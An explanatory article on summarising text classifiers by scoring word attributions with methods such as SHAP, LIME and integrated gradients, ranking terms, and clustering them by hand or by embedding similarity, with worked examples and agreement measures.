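# Summarising a text classifier by clustering its most influential terms, and measuring what the clusters cover

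## How a classifier's predictions become a ranked list of terms

A text classifier assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" and "genuine". Many current classifiers are fine-tuned language models, meaning language models trained further on labelled examples of the task. They are accurate but opaque, and people who depend on them want to know which words drive their predictions. One way to find out is to score how much each word pushed each prediction, combine each word's scores across the corpus (the collection of documents under study), and group the highest-scoring words into named clusters such as "money" or "illness". A coverage figure then measures how much of the classifier's evidence the clusters account for.

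The clusters can come from people, a measure of similarity between words, or the classifier's internals. All three approaches usually start from a ranked list of terms, which are words or short phrases in the input. Making that list involves several choices that are easy to overlook because the finished list looks like a direct readout of the model.

### Why a language model has no list of word weights

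Some classifiers do come with a readable list. Logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, counts the words in a document, multiplies each count by a weight learned in training, and adds up the products:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the count of word $j$, $w_j$ is its weight, $b$ is a constant, and a final step turns the total into a probability. Sorting the vocabulary by $w_j$ gives the summary directly. *Class Explanations* (Saynova, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2023) did this for a classifier trained on speeches from the Swedish parliament to tell Social Democrats from Moderates, the two main parties. The words "sjuka" (sick) and "arbetslösa" (unemployed) had heavy weights, but so did "också" (also).

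The team then fine-tuned BERT, a widely used language model, on the same task, but BERT provides no such list. A tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a long row of numbers, called an embedding, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts a token's numbers according to the tokens around it. "Cold" can therefore make the model more likely to predict a complaint in "cold shower" and less likely in "cold beer", so BERT stores no single weight for the word. Kancharla (2026) observes in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* that the complexity that makes these models perform well also makes their predictions hard to trace. The gain in accuracy may be modest. On the Swedish speeches, BERT reached 78.4% and logistic regression 76.9%.

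An attribution score measures the effect of a single occurrence of a term on a single prediction. The score is positive if the occurrence pushed the classifier's output towards the class in question and negative if it pushed the output away.

### Scoring one prediction

The simplest way to score a term is to delete it, run the classifier again and measure the drop in output, $f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$, where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without term $i$. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) applied this method to words, phrases and units inside the network.

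Erasure gives misleading scores when the effect of one term depends on another. Suppose a review contains the phrase "not clean", and the classifier's complaint output is 1 only when both words are present. Deleting either word lowers the output to 0, so each word scores 1 and the scores add up to 2, twice the output they should explain. If a review instead contains "filthy" and "dirty", and either word is enough for an output of 1, deleting one changes nothing, so both words score 0.

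Shapley values, which come from game theory, get round this by averaging over every order in which the terms could enter the text. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the method known as SHAP on them. The score of term $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

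where $N$ is the set of terms in the text, $S$ is any subset without $i$, and $v(S)$ is the classifier's output when only the terms in $S$ are present. The fraction is the probability that, in a random order of arrival, exactly the terms in $S$ come before $i$. For "not clean" the formula gives each word ½, and for "filthy" and "dirty" it gives ½ each as well.

Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, give an example using FinBERT, a version of BERT for financial text whose output they put on a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). A sentence reporting strong earnings for the quarter gets 0.94. They measure each phrase's contribution against a baseline, a neutral sentence about a financial statement that gets −0.04. The Shapley scores are 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for "for this quarter". These add up to 0.98, the difference between the outputs for the two sentences.

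An exact calculation requires running the classifier on every subset of terms, which means eight runs for three terms and more than a million for twenty. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) treats about twenty features as the practical limit, beyond which software has to sample subsets.

LIME, which stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, replaces the classifier near one document with a small linear model. On text, as Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, describe it, LIME makes many copies of the document with words deleted, runs the classifier on each, gives more weight to copies close to the original, and fits a linear model to the results. The coefficients are the scores. In symbols LIME looks for the linear model $g$ that minimises

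$$L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $L$ measures the mismatch between $g$ and the classifier $f$, $\pi_x$ is the weighting by closeness, and $\Omega$ is a penalty on complicated models. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME is one step away from SHAP. If one drops the penalty and picks a particular weighting, the regression returns exactly the Shapley values. That weighting is infinite for the copy with every word and for the copy with none, so the fitted model must match the classifier at both ends. LIME's usual settings impose no such match.

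Erasure, SHAP and LIME need only the classifier's outputs. Other methods need access to the model's internals because they use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as an input number changes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, note that people who debug linear models look at weight times input value, and that gradient times input is the natural counterpart for a network. For text, the input numbers are the token embeddings, so the analyst multiplies each number in a token's embedding by its gradient and adds up the products.

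This method's weakness is that a gradient describes only how the output changes near the input. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so the score is 0 too, even though $x$ alone took the output from 0 to 1. Something similar can happen with a review so plainly negative that the classifier's output has levelled off near its maximum.

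Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects the gradient along the whole straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, as it should be. For text, the suggested baseline is an embedding of all zeros.

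### Which scores add up, and what follows

Shapley values and integrated gradients share a property called completeness, or local accuracy:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

With Shapley values and integrated gradients, the scores in one document add up to the difference between the classifier's output on the document and its output on the baseline. Erasure, gradient times embedding and LIME as normally run don't guarantee this. On a purely linear model with a zero baseline, erasure, gradient times input, Shapley values and integrated gradients all score a term as its weight times its count. They give different scores once terms interact, as they nearly always do in a language model.

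Completeness means that a document's scores add up to the change in the classifier's output for that document. According to *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron* (2022), this allows one to read each attribution as a portion of that change, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) uses it to interpret a score's size and sign. Completeness also justifies adding scores across a corpus, because they sum to the total change over all documents, and a term's total is its part of that change. Erasure scores can also be added, but the total may count the effect of "not clean" twice and leave out the effect of "filthy, dirty", so a percentage of that total, including a coverage percentage, has no clear meaning.

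Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two complete methods on the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assign the whole change to $x_1$, the value that limits the minimum, while Shapley values give each variable half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer "seems somewhat subjective". The division also depends on the baseline. In an example from Sarpong and Commey, with the function $x_1 x_2$ and an input of (1, 1), integrated gradients give (½, ½) when the baseline is (0, 0) and (0, 1) when it is (1, 0). Neither answer is a mistake, since each explains the change from a different baseline.

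The analyst must also choose which output to explain. Chen and Guo explain the probability of one class at a time, whereas Sarpong and Commey define the scores on the raw class score, before it is converted to a probability. The choice affects corpus totals. A probability cannot change by more than 1, so no single review can contribute a net total above 1. Raw scores have no such limit, so a few very emphatic reviews may supply much of a term's total.

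In practice, integrated gradients add up only roughly, because software replaces the integral with a finite number of steps. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, measured the resulting error on a model that rates how goal-directed a text is. The error had mostly stopped shrinking by 300 steps. They preferred the all-zero embedding among four baselines, partly because the model's output on it was usually closest to zero. At that setting, a short text took about 0.45 seconds, so 10,000 would take an hour and a quarter. A method related to SHAP took a tenth of the time but did worse in deletion tests.

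### From scores to a list

The scores so far belong to tokens, but readers want words. The tokeniser in that study split "unmotivated" into three pieces, so Aghababaei and colleagues added the pieces' scores to get one score for the word. With an additive method, this preserves the total score. In a sentence containing "not lazy", most of the score went to "not", so the team used a grammatical parse to group related words and added their scores together. This is one reason to let a term be a short phrase. Capitalisation can also divide a word's score between two entries, and both may then fall below the cutoff. Some of the explanations that Saynova and colleagues print, for example, list "vi" and "Vi" (we) as separate features.

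Other cleaning steps are safe only for display. To make their highlighted text easier to read, Aghababaei and colleagues set to zero any score whose sign opposed the sentence's overall rating, and hid scores below the average. If an analyst did this before adding up scores across a corpus, the totals would no longer match the classifier's output.

The next step is to choose which documents to include. Saynova and colleagues keep only speeches that the classifier got right, which suits a reader who wants to know what distinguishes a party's speeches. They note that one can study the errors instead. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, take every document that the classifier assigned to the class, rightly or wrongly. This seems the better default for auditing a classifier, because a word that regularly triggers false positives has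 much of its influence in documents that a correct-only list leaves out.

Some methods also trim each document's list of words before combining scores across documents. Saynova and colleagues take the ten highest-scoring words per speech from LIME and group them by sign, with positive scores counting for one party and negative scores for the other. A word can appear in both groups, as "budgetpropositionen" (the budget bill) did. Trimming excludes many tiny scores, but it also excludes a word that ranks eleventh in every speech.

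A minimum frequency then removes words that rank highly by chance. Mor and colleagues drop words with fewer than five occurrences, and Saynova and colleagues drop words found in two or fewer speeches, which cut the Moderate list from 2,043 words to 1,456. This matters in small corpora, where an unrelated word can easily rank highly. Aghababaei and colleagues trained a classifier on 336 stories of verbal abuse, deliberately letting it memorise them, and listed the top twenty words per class. The list for the 90 stories with the highest ratings of fear includes "pizza" as well as "scary", "afraid" and "violence".

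### Sum or mean

The last step is to combine each term's scores into one number, its aggregate score, and keep the $k$ terms with the highest aggregate scores, called the top-k list. For example, suppose an invented classifier flags hotel reviews as complaints, and its attribution scores are on the probability scale. The scores below count only contributions that raise the probability of the complaint class.

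| Term | Occurrences | Mean score | Total score | Rank by total | Rank by mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dirty | 40 | 0.50 | 20 | 1 | 2= |
| rude | 30 | 0.50 | 15 | 2 | 2= |
| refund | 25 | 0.40 | 10 | 3 | 5= |
| smell | 20 | 0.40 | 8 | 4 | 5= |
| stained | 10 | 0.60 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| ignored | 10 | 0.50 | 5 | 6 | 2= |
| not | 100 | 0.04 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| monday | 8 | 0.25 | 2 | 8 | 7 |

The total is the mean multiplied by the number of occurrences, so a word can rank high just because it is common. "Not" hardly moves any single prediction, yet its total is higher than that of "monday". With 600 occurrences at the same mean, its total would be 24 and it would rank first. Ranking by the mean removes this effect, putting "stained" first and tying "ignored" with "dirty" and "rude". With a cut at four terms, the total gives dirty, rude, refund and smell, while the mean gives stained, dirty, rude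 and ignored, so half the list changes even though the classifier and its scores are the same.

Reordering these eight terms by mean score understates the difference between the two rankings, because the terms were chosen by their total scores. Ranking the full vocabulary by mean score would bring in words that are not in the table. If "cockroach" occurred once, with a score of 0.9, it would rank above all eight terms.

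Mor and colleagues ran into both problems on real data. Their attribution method, Anchor, randomly replaces words in a document with plausible substitutes. A word is an anchor if the classifier's prediction nearly always stays the same when that word is kept. Each occurrence of a word either is an anchor or isn't, so aggregation becomes counting. Let $A^+$ be the number of a word's occurrences that are anchors for a class and $A^-$ the number that are not. The table lists three aggregation rules, with some of the words each one ranked highest for genuine reviews in a data set of toy reviews, some genuine and some spam.

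| Rule | Aggregate score | Among the top ten words |
|---|---|---|
| Square root | $\sqrt{A^+}$ | not, but, it, the, disappointment, to |
| Average | $A^+ / (A^+ + A^-)$ | narrower, tipping, expanding, mouths |
| Probabilistic | $2a^+ - a^-$ | not, but, disappointment, broke, small, waste |

Taking the square root doesn't change the order of the counts, so this rule ranks words, including function words, just as a plain sum would. It does change their proportions, which would alter any coverage figure weighted by score. For example, totals of 20 and 5 have a ratio of 4:1, but their square roots have a ratio of 2:1. The average gives the highest possible score to a word that occurs only once and is an anchor in that occurrence.

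The probabilistic rule is the paper's own proposal. Here $a^+$ is the word's share of all anchor occurrences in the class, and $a^-$ is its share of all non-anchor occurrences. The factor of 2 comes from the paper's noise setting, which assumes that half of all anchors are spurious. A word such as "the" makes up a large share of the non-anchors, so the subtraction lowers its score. In a set of tweets about the pandemic, "corona" ranked in the top twenty under the square root and 752nd under the probabilistic rule.

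Mor and colleagues also tested the rules by deleting the top words from the documents and measuring how far the probability of the class fell. The average did worst. The square root and the probabilistic rule performed about equally well, as did a fourth rule that lowers the scores of words serving as anchors for several classes. The case for the probabilistic rule therefore depends on how its lists read, and even those included "not", "but" and "it" until the team filtered out stop words, very common words that carry little content.

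Saynova and colleagues add up a word's LIME scores and divide by all its occurrences in the explained speeches, including those where the word was not in the top ten. A common word that only occasionally matters therefore ranks low, because its small sum is divided by a large count. The Moderate list begins with "vänsterregering" (left-wing government), "fattigdomsbekämpning" (poverty alleviation) and "bidragsberoende" (benefits dependency), and ends with "som", "ett" and "en" (as, one, one). For comparison, they ran SP-LIME, a companion to LIME that picks representative documents using the square root of each word's summed scores. The explanation of its top-ranked speech consisted mostly of words like "is", "the" and "we".

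The first list isn't necessarily better, because the classifier may well rely on the common words. Two human annotators guessed the party of 100 speeches with 58% and 56% accuracy, barely above chance, while both classifiers passed 76%. The paper suggests that the models picked up patterns of speech as well as policy. Saynova and colleagues also sorted words on a scale from generic to political, using embeddings trained on general Swedish text. Consistent with the paper's suggestion, the ten explaining words leaned towards the generic end in 1,789 of the 2,000 validation speeches. The scale's zero point is somewhat arbitrary, so the exact proportion means little, but a rule or filter that removes generic words from this classifier's list probably removes a good part of its evidence.

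For the hotel classifier, ranking terms by total attribution and cutting the list at $k = 8$ leaves a list that includes "not" and "monday". The eight terms account for 70 of the corpus's 140 points of positive attribution. The other 70 points are spread over at least 35 lower-ranked terms, none with a total above 2.

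## The case for letting people form and name the clusters

A hotel manager reading the eight-term complaint list would probably put "dirty", "smell" and "stained" under housekeeping and "rude" and "ignored" under staff. An auditor deciding whether to trust the classifier would instead group "dirty" with "rude", because either is a good reason to call a review a complaint. The auditor would put "Monday" in a separate group, because it may rank highly only through an accident of the data, such as one disastrous Monday in the months the reviews come from. Both groupings are sound, and the attribution scores give no reason to prefer one over the other.

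The main argument for having people form the clusters is that a summary is meant to answer someone's question about the classifier, and only the people asking know which distinctions matter. The clearest example is the distinction between terms that are legitimate evidence and terms that are not. In a classifier that screens job applications, "she" might predict past hiring decisions very well even though the employer must not rely on it, and no statistic computed from the hiring data would reveal that rule.

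People also bring knowledge of where the texts came from. Wong, Bulathwela and Cukurova (2025), in *Explainable Collaborative Problem Solving Diagnosis with BERT using SHAP*, studied BERT models that classify what students say while solving a problem together. They averaged each word's SHAP scores, listed the top 20 words per class and sorted them by eye. For the "negative affective state" class, they found bewilderment ("huh", "wah"), swearing, unwillingness to engage ("whatever", "stop") and complaints of difficulty ("impossible", "confusing"). They put "hai" with the complaints because it stands for a sigh, and recognised "wal" and "ao" as two halves of "walao", a Singaporean expression of surprise.

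The team also compared the words with the students' task materials. "Radius" occurs six times in the problem and never in the instructions for tackling it, so it makes sense that the word counts towards the class for discussing the problem. They found no meaningful connection for "02" and "10", which ranked highly for another class. A general measure of word similarity doesn't take the task materials into account.

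### An older practice

Social scientists sorted words by hand long before they had neural classifiers. The General Inquirer, a program that Philip Stone and colleagues developed at Harvard in the 1960s, counted how many words in a text fell into categories that researchers had drawn up. For LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), which James Pennebaker and colleagues developed in the 1990s, panels of judges decided which words belonged in each category. Both belong to content analysis, which *Learning from Machines* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2022) describes as a systematic way for people to estimate how often concepts occur in a corpus.

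These dictionaries start with categories and look for the words in texts. With a top-k list, people instead start with the words the classifier supplies and form categories from them. The safeguards of content analysis still apply, chiefly written definitions and judges who work independently.

### The procedure, step by step

The analyst fixes $k$ and any minimum frequency before anyone looks at the terms. For example, *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) set a minimum of 20 occurrences when listing the words its classifiers used to guess an applicant's gender, and then grouped the words by part of speech. An analyst who chooses the cutoff afterwards can easily make the clusters look more complete than they are. If the hotel list stopped at six terms instead of eight, it would lose "not" and "monday", and every remaining term would fit a cluster.

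Annotators then need to see each term in example sentences. Jacobs-Harukawa points out that it is hard to guess which American party says "mother" more in abortion debates (Republicans do, by a wide margin). *From Directions to Regions* (2026) gives its annotators each token with the surrounding text and tells them to look up unfamiliar words. A random sample of sentences is safer than the highest-scoring ones, which may all use the term in the same way.

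The next step is to write a codebook, which gives each cluster a name, a definition, examples and rules for borderline cases. A trial run usually exposes gaps in it. In *Weakly supervised text classification on free-text comments in patient-reported outcome measures*, three experts independently applied draft themes to 100 patients' comments and noted any missing themes. The team calculated agreement for each theme and used the comments with very high or very low agreement to start the discussion.

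Once the codebook is settled, two or more annotators assign the terms independently. They need a "none" option, or they will force stray terms into the nearest cluster. They should also be able to put a term in more than one cluster. In *Identifying the Underlying Factors Associated With Patients' Attitudes Toward Antidepressants*, annotators could assign a sentence to more than one theme, and they marked one that reported both help and side effects under both themes.

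The analyst then measures agreement. The raw percentage is misleading, because two people who assign terms at random will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of terms on which two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each annotator assigned terms at random but put the same number in each cluster as before. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators sort the hotel terms as follows.

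| Term | Annotator A | Annotator B |
|---|---|---|
| dirty, smell, stained | cleanliness | cleanliness |
| rude, ignored | service | service |
| refund | service | none |
| monday | none | service |
| not | none | none |

They agree on six of the eight terms, so $p_o = 0.75$. Each put three terms under cleanliness, three under service and two under none, so

$$p_e = \left(\tfrac{3}{8}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{3}{8}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{2}{8}\right)^2 \approx 0.34, \qquad \kappa \approx \frac{0.75 - 0.34}{1 - 0.34} \approx 0.62$$

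If annotator A had also put "monday" under service, kappa would have been 0.80, so a kappa from such a short list is unreliable. A list of a hundred terms gives a more stable value.

Kappa in this form applies only when each term belongs to one cluster. When terms can belong to several, the analyst treats each cluster as a separate yes-or-no question and calculates a kappa for each. Separate kappas are also useful when each term has only one cluster. In the example, kappa is 1 for cleanliness but only 0.47 for service, which shows where the codebook needs work. In the antidepressant study, the overall kappa was 0.75, but individual kappas ranged from 0.50, for positive interactions with a doctor, to 0.89, for mild distress from side effects. For three or more annotators, the analyst can use related measures such as Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha.

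The annotators record the agreement figure before they meet to settle their differences. Lalk, Steinbrenner and colleagues (2024) followed this pattern in *Measuring Alliance and Symptom Severity in Psychotherapy Transcripts Using Bert Topic Modeling*, but with topics (machine-made groups of related words) rather than single terms. Two master's students in clinical psychology independently grouped the topics into themes and then held a consensus meeting, where a doctoral student mediated any remaining disagreements. The antidepressant study applied a stricter rule and put any sentence the annotators could not agree on under "others".

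Finally, the analyst publishes the whole list, including the terms that fit no cluster. *Identifying features of risk periods for suicide attempts* sorted 390 words from clinical notes into 17 categories of 3 to 91 words, but readers can get the complete list only on request. The largest category combines terms for suicide risk with "formal clinical distancing language". Without seeing its 91 words, readers can't tell whether they belong together or the label is just broad. A broad label raises coverage without explaining more.

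### Two tests of human judgement

Before language models could label clusters, two research teams used crowd workers to judge a classifier's evidence. In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) tested whether such judgements were good enough to repair the classifier. They used convolutional networks, an older type of model that detects short sequences of words. Each network had 30 internal features, and the team drew a word cloud for each feature from the phrases that activated it, so the network formed the groups rather than the workers. For each cloud, ten workers said which class, if any, it suggested. In the main experiments, the team switched off any feature for which the majority's answer didn't match the class the network used it for, then retrained the final layer.

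A preliminary experiment tested whether the workers' ratings reflected how much each feature mattered to the classifier. On restaurant reviews, switching off the ten highest-rated features hurt the classifier's performance much more than switching off the middle ten, and switching off the bottom ten slightly improved it. On product reviews, the bottom ten contained a little useful information.

The clearest success involved a classifier that distinguished Christian from atheist posts in an online newsgroup. Many of its prominent words for atheism were people's names, such as Keith and Gregg. The workers' answers led the team to switch off about 14 of the 30 features. This removed evidence that was useful only in the original data. The macro F1 score, which averages a measure of accuracy over the classes, fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on newsgroup posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages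 about religion.

Switching off the features that workers rejected had mixed effects on gender bias. In a classifier that sorted biographies into surgeons and nurses, it reduced the gender gap in false positives from 0.250 to 0.163 and the gap in false negatives from 0.338 to 0.149. In a detector of abusive language, however, it made the bias worse. Many of the detector's features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women. The workers were asked whether a cloud suggested abuse, and they correctly said that it did, so those features stayed on. One annotator then switched off every feature involving gendered words, 18 out of 30 on average. This reduced most of the bias measures but also lowered macro F1 by 4% on one data set and 1% on the other.

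Although the workers gave good answers to the question they were asked, the team needed a different question answered. This failure supports the argument for human judgement, but it also shows how much the results depend on the codebook.

In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) sorted influential words into genuine words, which bear on the correct label, and spurious words, or shortcuts, which only tend to occur with it. In film reviews, "good" is a genuine word, while "Spielberg" is a shortcut because it tends to appear with praise. They tried to automate the sorting and used people to check the result.

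Their method first ranks words by attention, a quantity inside BERT that indicates how much the model draws on each word. It then flags words that matter in one data set but not in another, such as "Spielberg", which is no help with restaurant reviews. This step also wrongly flags words such as "delicious", which are genuine evidence but specific to one subject, so the method finally replaces each flagged word with synonyms. If the classifier's accuracy changes a lot, the word is probably a shortcut. In one kitchen review, changing "bread" to "loaf" turned the prediction from negative to positive.

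Three crowd workers then looked at each word in several sample sentences and said whether it determined the sentiment. The table gives the share of the top 50 words that they confirmed as shortcuts after each step.

| Data set | Ranking by attention | Comparing data sets | Swapping synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Restaurant reviews | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Kitchen product reviews | 78% | 100% | 100% |

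Each step helped, but people still rejected about two thirds of the final list for film reviews. For kitchen products, where the list was full of brand names such as Pyrex and Cuisinart, they accepted every word. An analyst can't know in advance how much of a list people will reject, which is a good reason to include the human check. A later method, in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023), achieved similar precision without a second data set and also relied on human annotators to decide which words were spurious.

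Wang and colleagues also tested how reliable the annotations were. The workers' intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement between raters on which 1 is perfect, was 0.72. For a batch of 25 words, annotators who saw every sentence containing the word agreed 84% of the time with those who saw only five, so five examples seem to be enough for most terms. Few workers chose the "unsure" option, so instructions should probably say that "none" is an acceptable answer.

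### Language models as annotators

Language models can now do much of this work quickly. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) gives a model the tokens that most strongly activate one internal feature, with their contexts and importance scores, and asks what connects them. In *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026), Specht, Krey and colleagues have a model label clusters of tokens as syntactic, semantic, mixed or unclear. It labelled 45.7% of the clusters from a Llama model as semantic, and 39.8% of those from a Qwen model. These percentages are only as reliable as the labelling model. *From Directions to Regions* asks people a similar question, and they choose from "semantic", "syntactic" and "none".

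The main danger is that a language model can produce a fluent name for words that have nothing in common, as Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Showing people the name isn't an adequate check, because they may find it reasonable without asking whether they would have thought of it themselves. The team needed a better test for Atlas, its library of 33,732 named concepts, which it built by having a language model tag millions of passages, clustering the tags with an algorithm, and having a language model name the clusters.

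For the human evaluation, they represented each concept by a list of words with high lift:

$$\text{lift}(w, c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}$$

A word $w$ with a lift of 10 is ten times as common in passages about concept $c$ as in the whole corpus. These words come from statistical association rather than a classifier's attribution scores, but annotators must still decide, as they would with a top-k list, whether a group of words has a common meaning and what to call it.

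In the first phase, nine annotators saw only lists of words. They named each list and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly it formed a recognisable concept. The 303 responses covered 100 concepts from different subjects. Annotators found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, rated 27% as borderline and called 17% incoherent or noisy. Agreement between annotators was moderate, with an intraclass correlation of 0.43.

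In the second phase, eight annotators rated how well several labels fitted each list, without knowing where the labels came from. Each set included the language model's label, usually two labels that people had written in the first phase, and two distractors taken from similar concepts. No one rated their own label. Across 34 concepts, the model's labels averaged 3.98 and the human labels 3.50. The distractors averaged only 2.72 and 2.08, which shows that the annotators weren't approving anything plausible. In paired comparisons, the model's label had a 62% chance of outscoring a human one.

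This is good evidence that a language model can name a group of words at least as well as one person working alone. It doesn't compare the model with several annotators who share a codebook and discuss their differences. It also doesn't test how well a model forms groups, because an algorithm had already formed them. The model's labels scored higher where the words were more coherent, which suggests that the names reflect the words. Yet even for the least coherent lists, annotators rated the model's labels 0.22 points above the human ones, so a convincing label is weak evidence of a coherent cluster.

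A language model could reasonably draft the clusters and labels for a top-k list. The annotators should try to name each cluster before seeing the draft, and be free to reject it.

### Whether different people form the same clusters

One objection is that if two analysts would group the same terms differently, the clusters describe the analyst as well as the classifier. *Exploratory Unstructured Data Analysis* (Eschner, Kramml and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to take this objection seriously. In the study, 20 university students and staff explored a collection and wrote down concepts that described it. Two coders merged equivalent labels, such as "men", "male" and "m", which left 343 concepts. About 60% of these were each named by only one participant, 24 were named by at least five, and none were named by everyone.

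The participants sorted 100 AI-generated pictures of people at work, each showing a different occupation. A picture gives people far more to remark on than a word does, and some of the rarer concepts were details such as a walkie-talkie or open hands. The participants also had no codebook and were asked only what was similar or different about the pictures. People would therefore probably disagree less about a top-k list than the 60% figure suggests. Differences in wording don't explain the figure, though, because the coders had already merged the synonyms.

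The study also found that, for 19 of the 20 participants, every photograph matched at least one of their own concepts. Very different sets of concepts can therefore cover the same collection completely, so high coverage doesn't show that one set is better than another.

Defenders of hand-made clusters can reply that people often agree when they apply the same written definitions, even though they naturally differ when they invent categories alone. In *Analysis of conceptual overlap among formal thought disorder rating scales in psychosis*, six experts used short descriptions of four computer-formed clusters to independently assign 103 items from psychiatric rating scales to those clusters. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.617 overall and ranged from 0.476 to 0.716 for individual clusters. Together with the 0.75 for sentences about antidepressants, this suggests that a codebook can make annotation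 reasonably consistent, though some clusters will remain hard to apply.

More than one reasonable codebook can be applied consistently. The hotel manager's and the auditor's could both produce a kappa of 0.9 and still divide the list differently. That is harmless if the summary states which question it answers. To find out how much the result depends on the codebook, an analyst can give a second team the same question and terms, have them write their own codebook, and compare the clusters.

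Annotators can also agree because they all leave out the same terms. The classifiers of Swedish parliamentary speeches seemed to rely partly on generic words, which annotators would probably all put under "none". Their kappa would then be high even though the clusters missed much of what the classifiers relied on.

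## The case for computing clusters from similarity between terms

A clustering algorithm applies the same rule to every term on the list, including the generic words that annotators tend to set aside. It takes a vector (a row of numbers) for each term and groups the terms whose vectors are close together. People may still name the groups, but they don't decide which terms go into them.

Computing clusters from similarity makes the result repeatable. Anyone who runs the algorithm on the same vectors with the same settings and random seed gets the same clusters, whereas the 20 people who sorted pictures for Eschner and colleagues came up with 343 concepts. Computing clusters also scales better than sorting terms by hand. One standard collection of bird photographs has 200 species, so a top-100 list for each gives 20,000 terms, which would take one annotator about 167 hours at 30 seconds a term.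 Finally, computed clusters can conflict with the analyst's expectations. An analyst who expects a hotel classifier to rely on cleanliness may file "smell" under housekeeping, even if the classifier uses the word quite differently from "dirty".

The analyst's expectations can still influence the clusters through the choice of settings. Someone who tries twenty combinations of vectors, algorithms and thresholds and publishes the tidiest result has in effect sorted the terms by hand. The remedy, as with the cutoff $k$, is to fix the settings before looking at the clusters.

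The most important choice is what "similar" means. "Dirty" and "rude" are alike in the class they point to and unlike in what they describe. Researchers have measured similarity by the terms' meaning in general text, by their position inside the classifier, and by their association with the classes. For the first two, the usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

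It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

### Similar meaning in general text

Software such as fastText learns a vector for each word from the words around it in a large collection of text, so words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. The classifier's training has no effect on these vectors, so they are an independent way to test whether its top terms belong together.

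Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2022) ran such a test in *Explaining Classes through Stable Word Attributions*. They trained XLM-R, a multilingual language model, to sort English web pages into registers, or kinds of writing, such as how-to guides, opinion and narrative. They scored words with integrated gradients, kept those that ranked highly across repeated training runs, and listed the top 100 for each register. For comparison, they also made lists with a linear classifier and with TF-IDF, which favours words that are frequent in one document but rare elsewhere.

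They then clustered the whole vocabulary of the corpus, not just the listed words, using fastText vectors of 300 numbers learned from 600 billion tokens of web text. Vectors of length 1 are points on the surface of a sphere, so the team used the von Mises-Fisher distribution, which works on a sphere much as a bell curve works on a line. The model is a mixture of $H$ such distributions, one per cluster:

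$$p(x) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \pi_h\, c(\kappa_h)\, e^{\kappa_h\, \mu_h \cdot x}$$

Here $\mu_h$ is the direction of the cluster's centre, $\kappa_h$ measures how tightly its words gather around that centre, $\pi_h$ is the cluster's share of the vocabulary, and $c(\kappa_h)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since both vectors have length 1, $\mu_h \cdot x$ is their cosine similarity. The team chose 500 clusters using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for each extra parameter. They saw no substantive difference by eye when they used fewer clusters.

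Next they called a cluster dense if its $\kappa$ was above average and checked where each method's keywords fell. The odds of a keyword coming from a dense cluster were 1.25 times as high for the language model's lists as for the other two methods combined (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.5). For proper nouns the odds ratio was 5.85 (3.07 to 11.1). Rönnqvist and colleagues conclude that the language model's keywords are more specific and coherent. However, the overall effect is small, and proper nouns probably account for much of it. They made up about 14% of the language model's keywords, against 6% for the linear classifier and 1% for TF-IDF. The list for narrative includes "bundesliga", "nba", "nfl" and "uefa", which are sports organisations, and such names appear in nearly interchangeable sentences.

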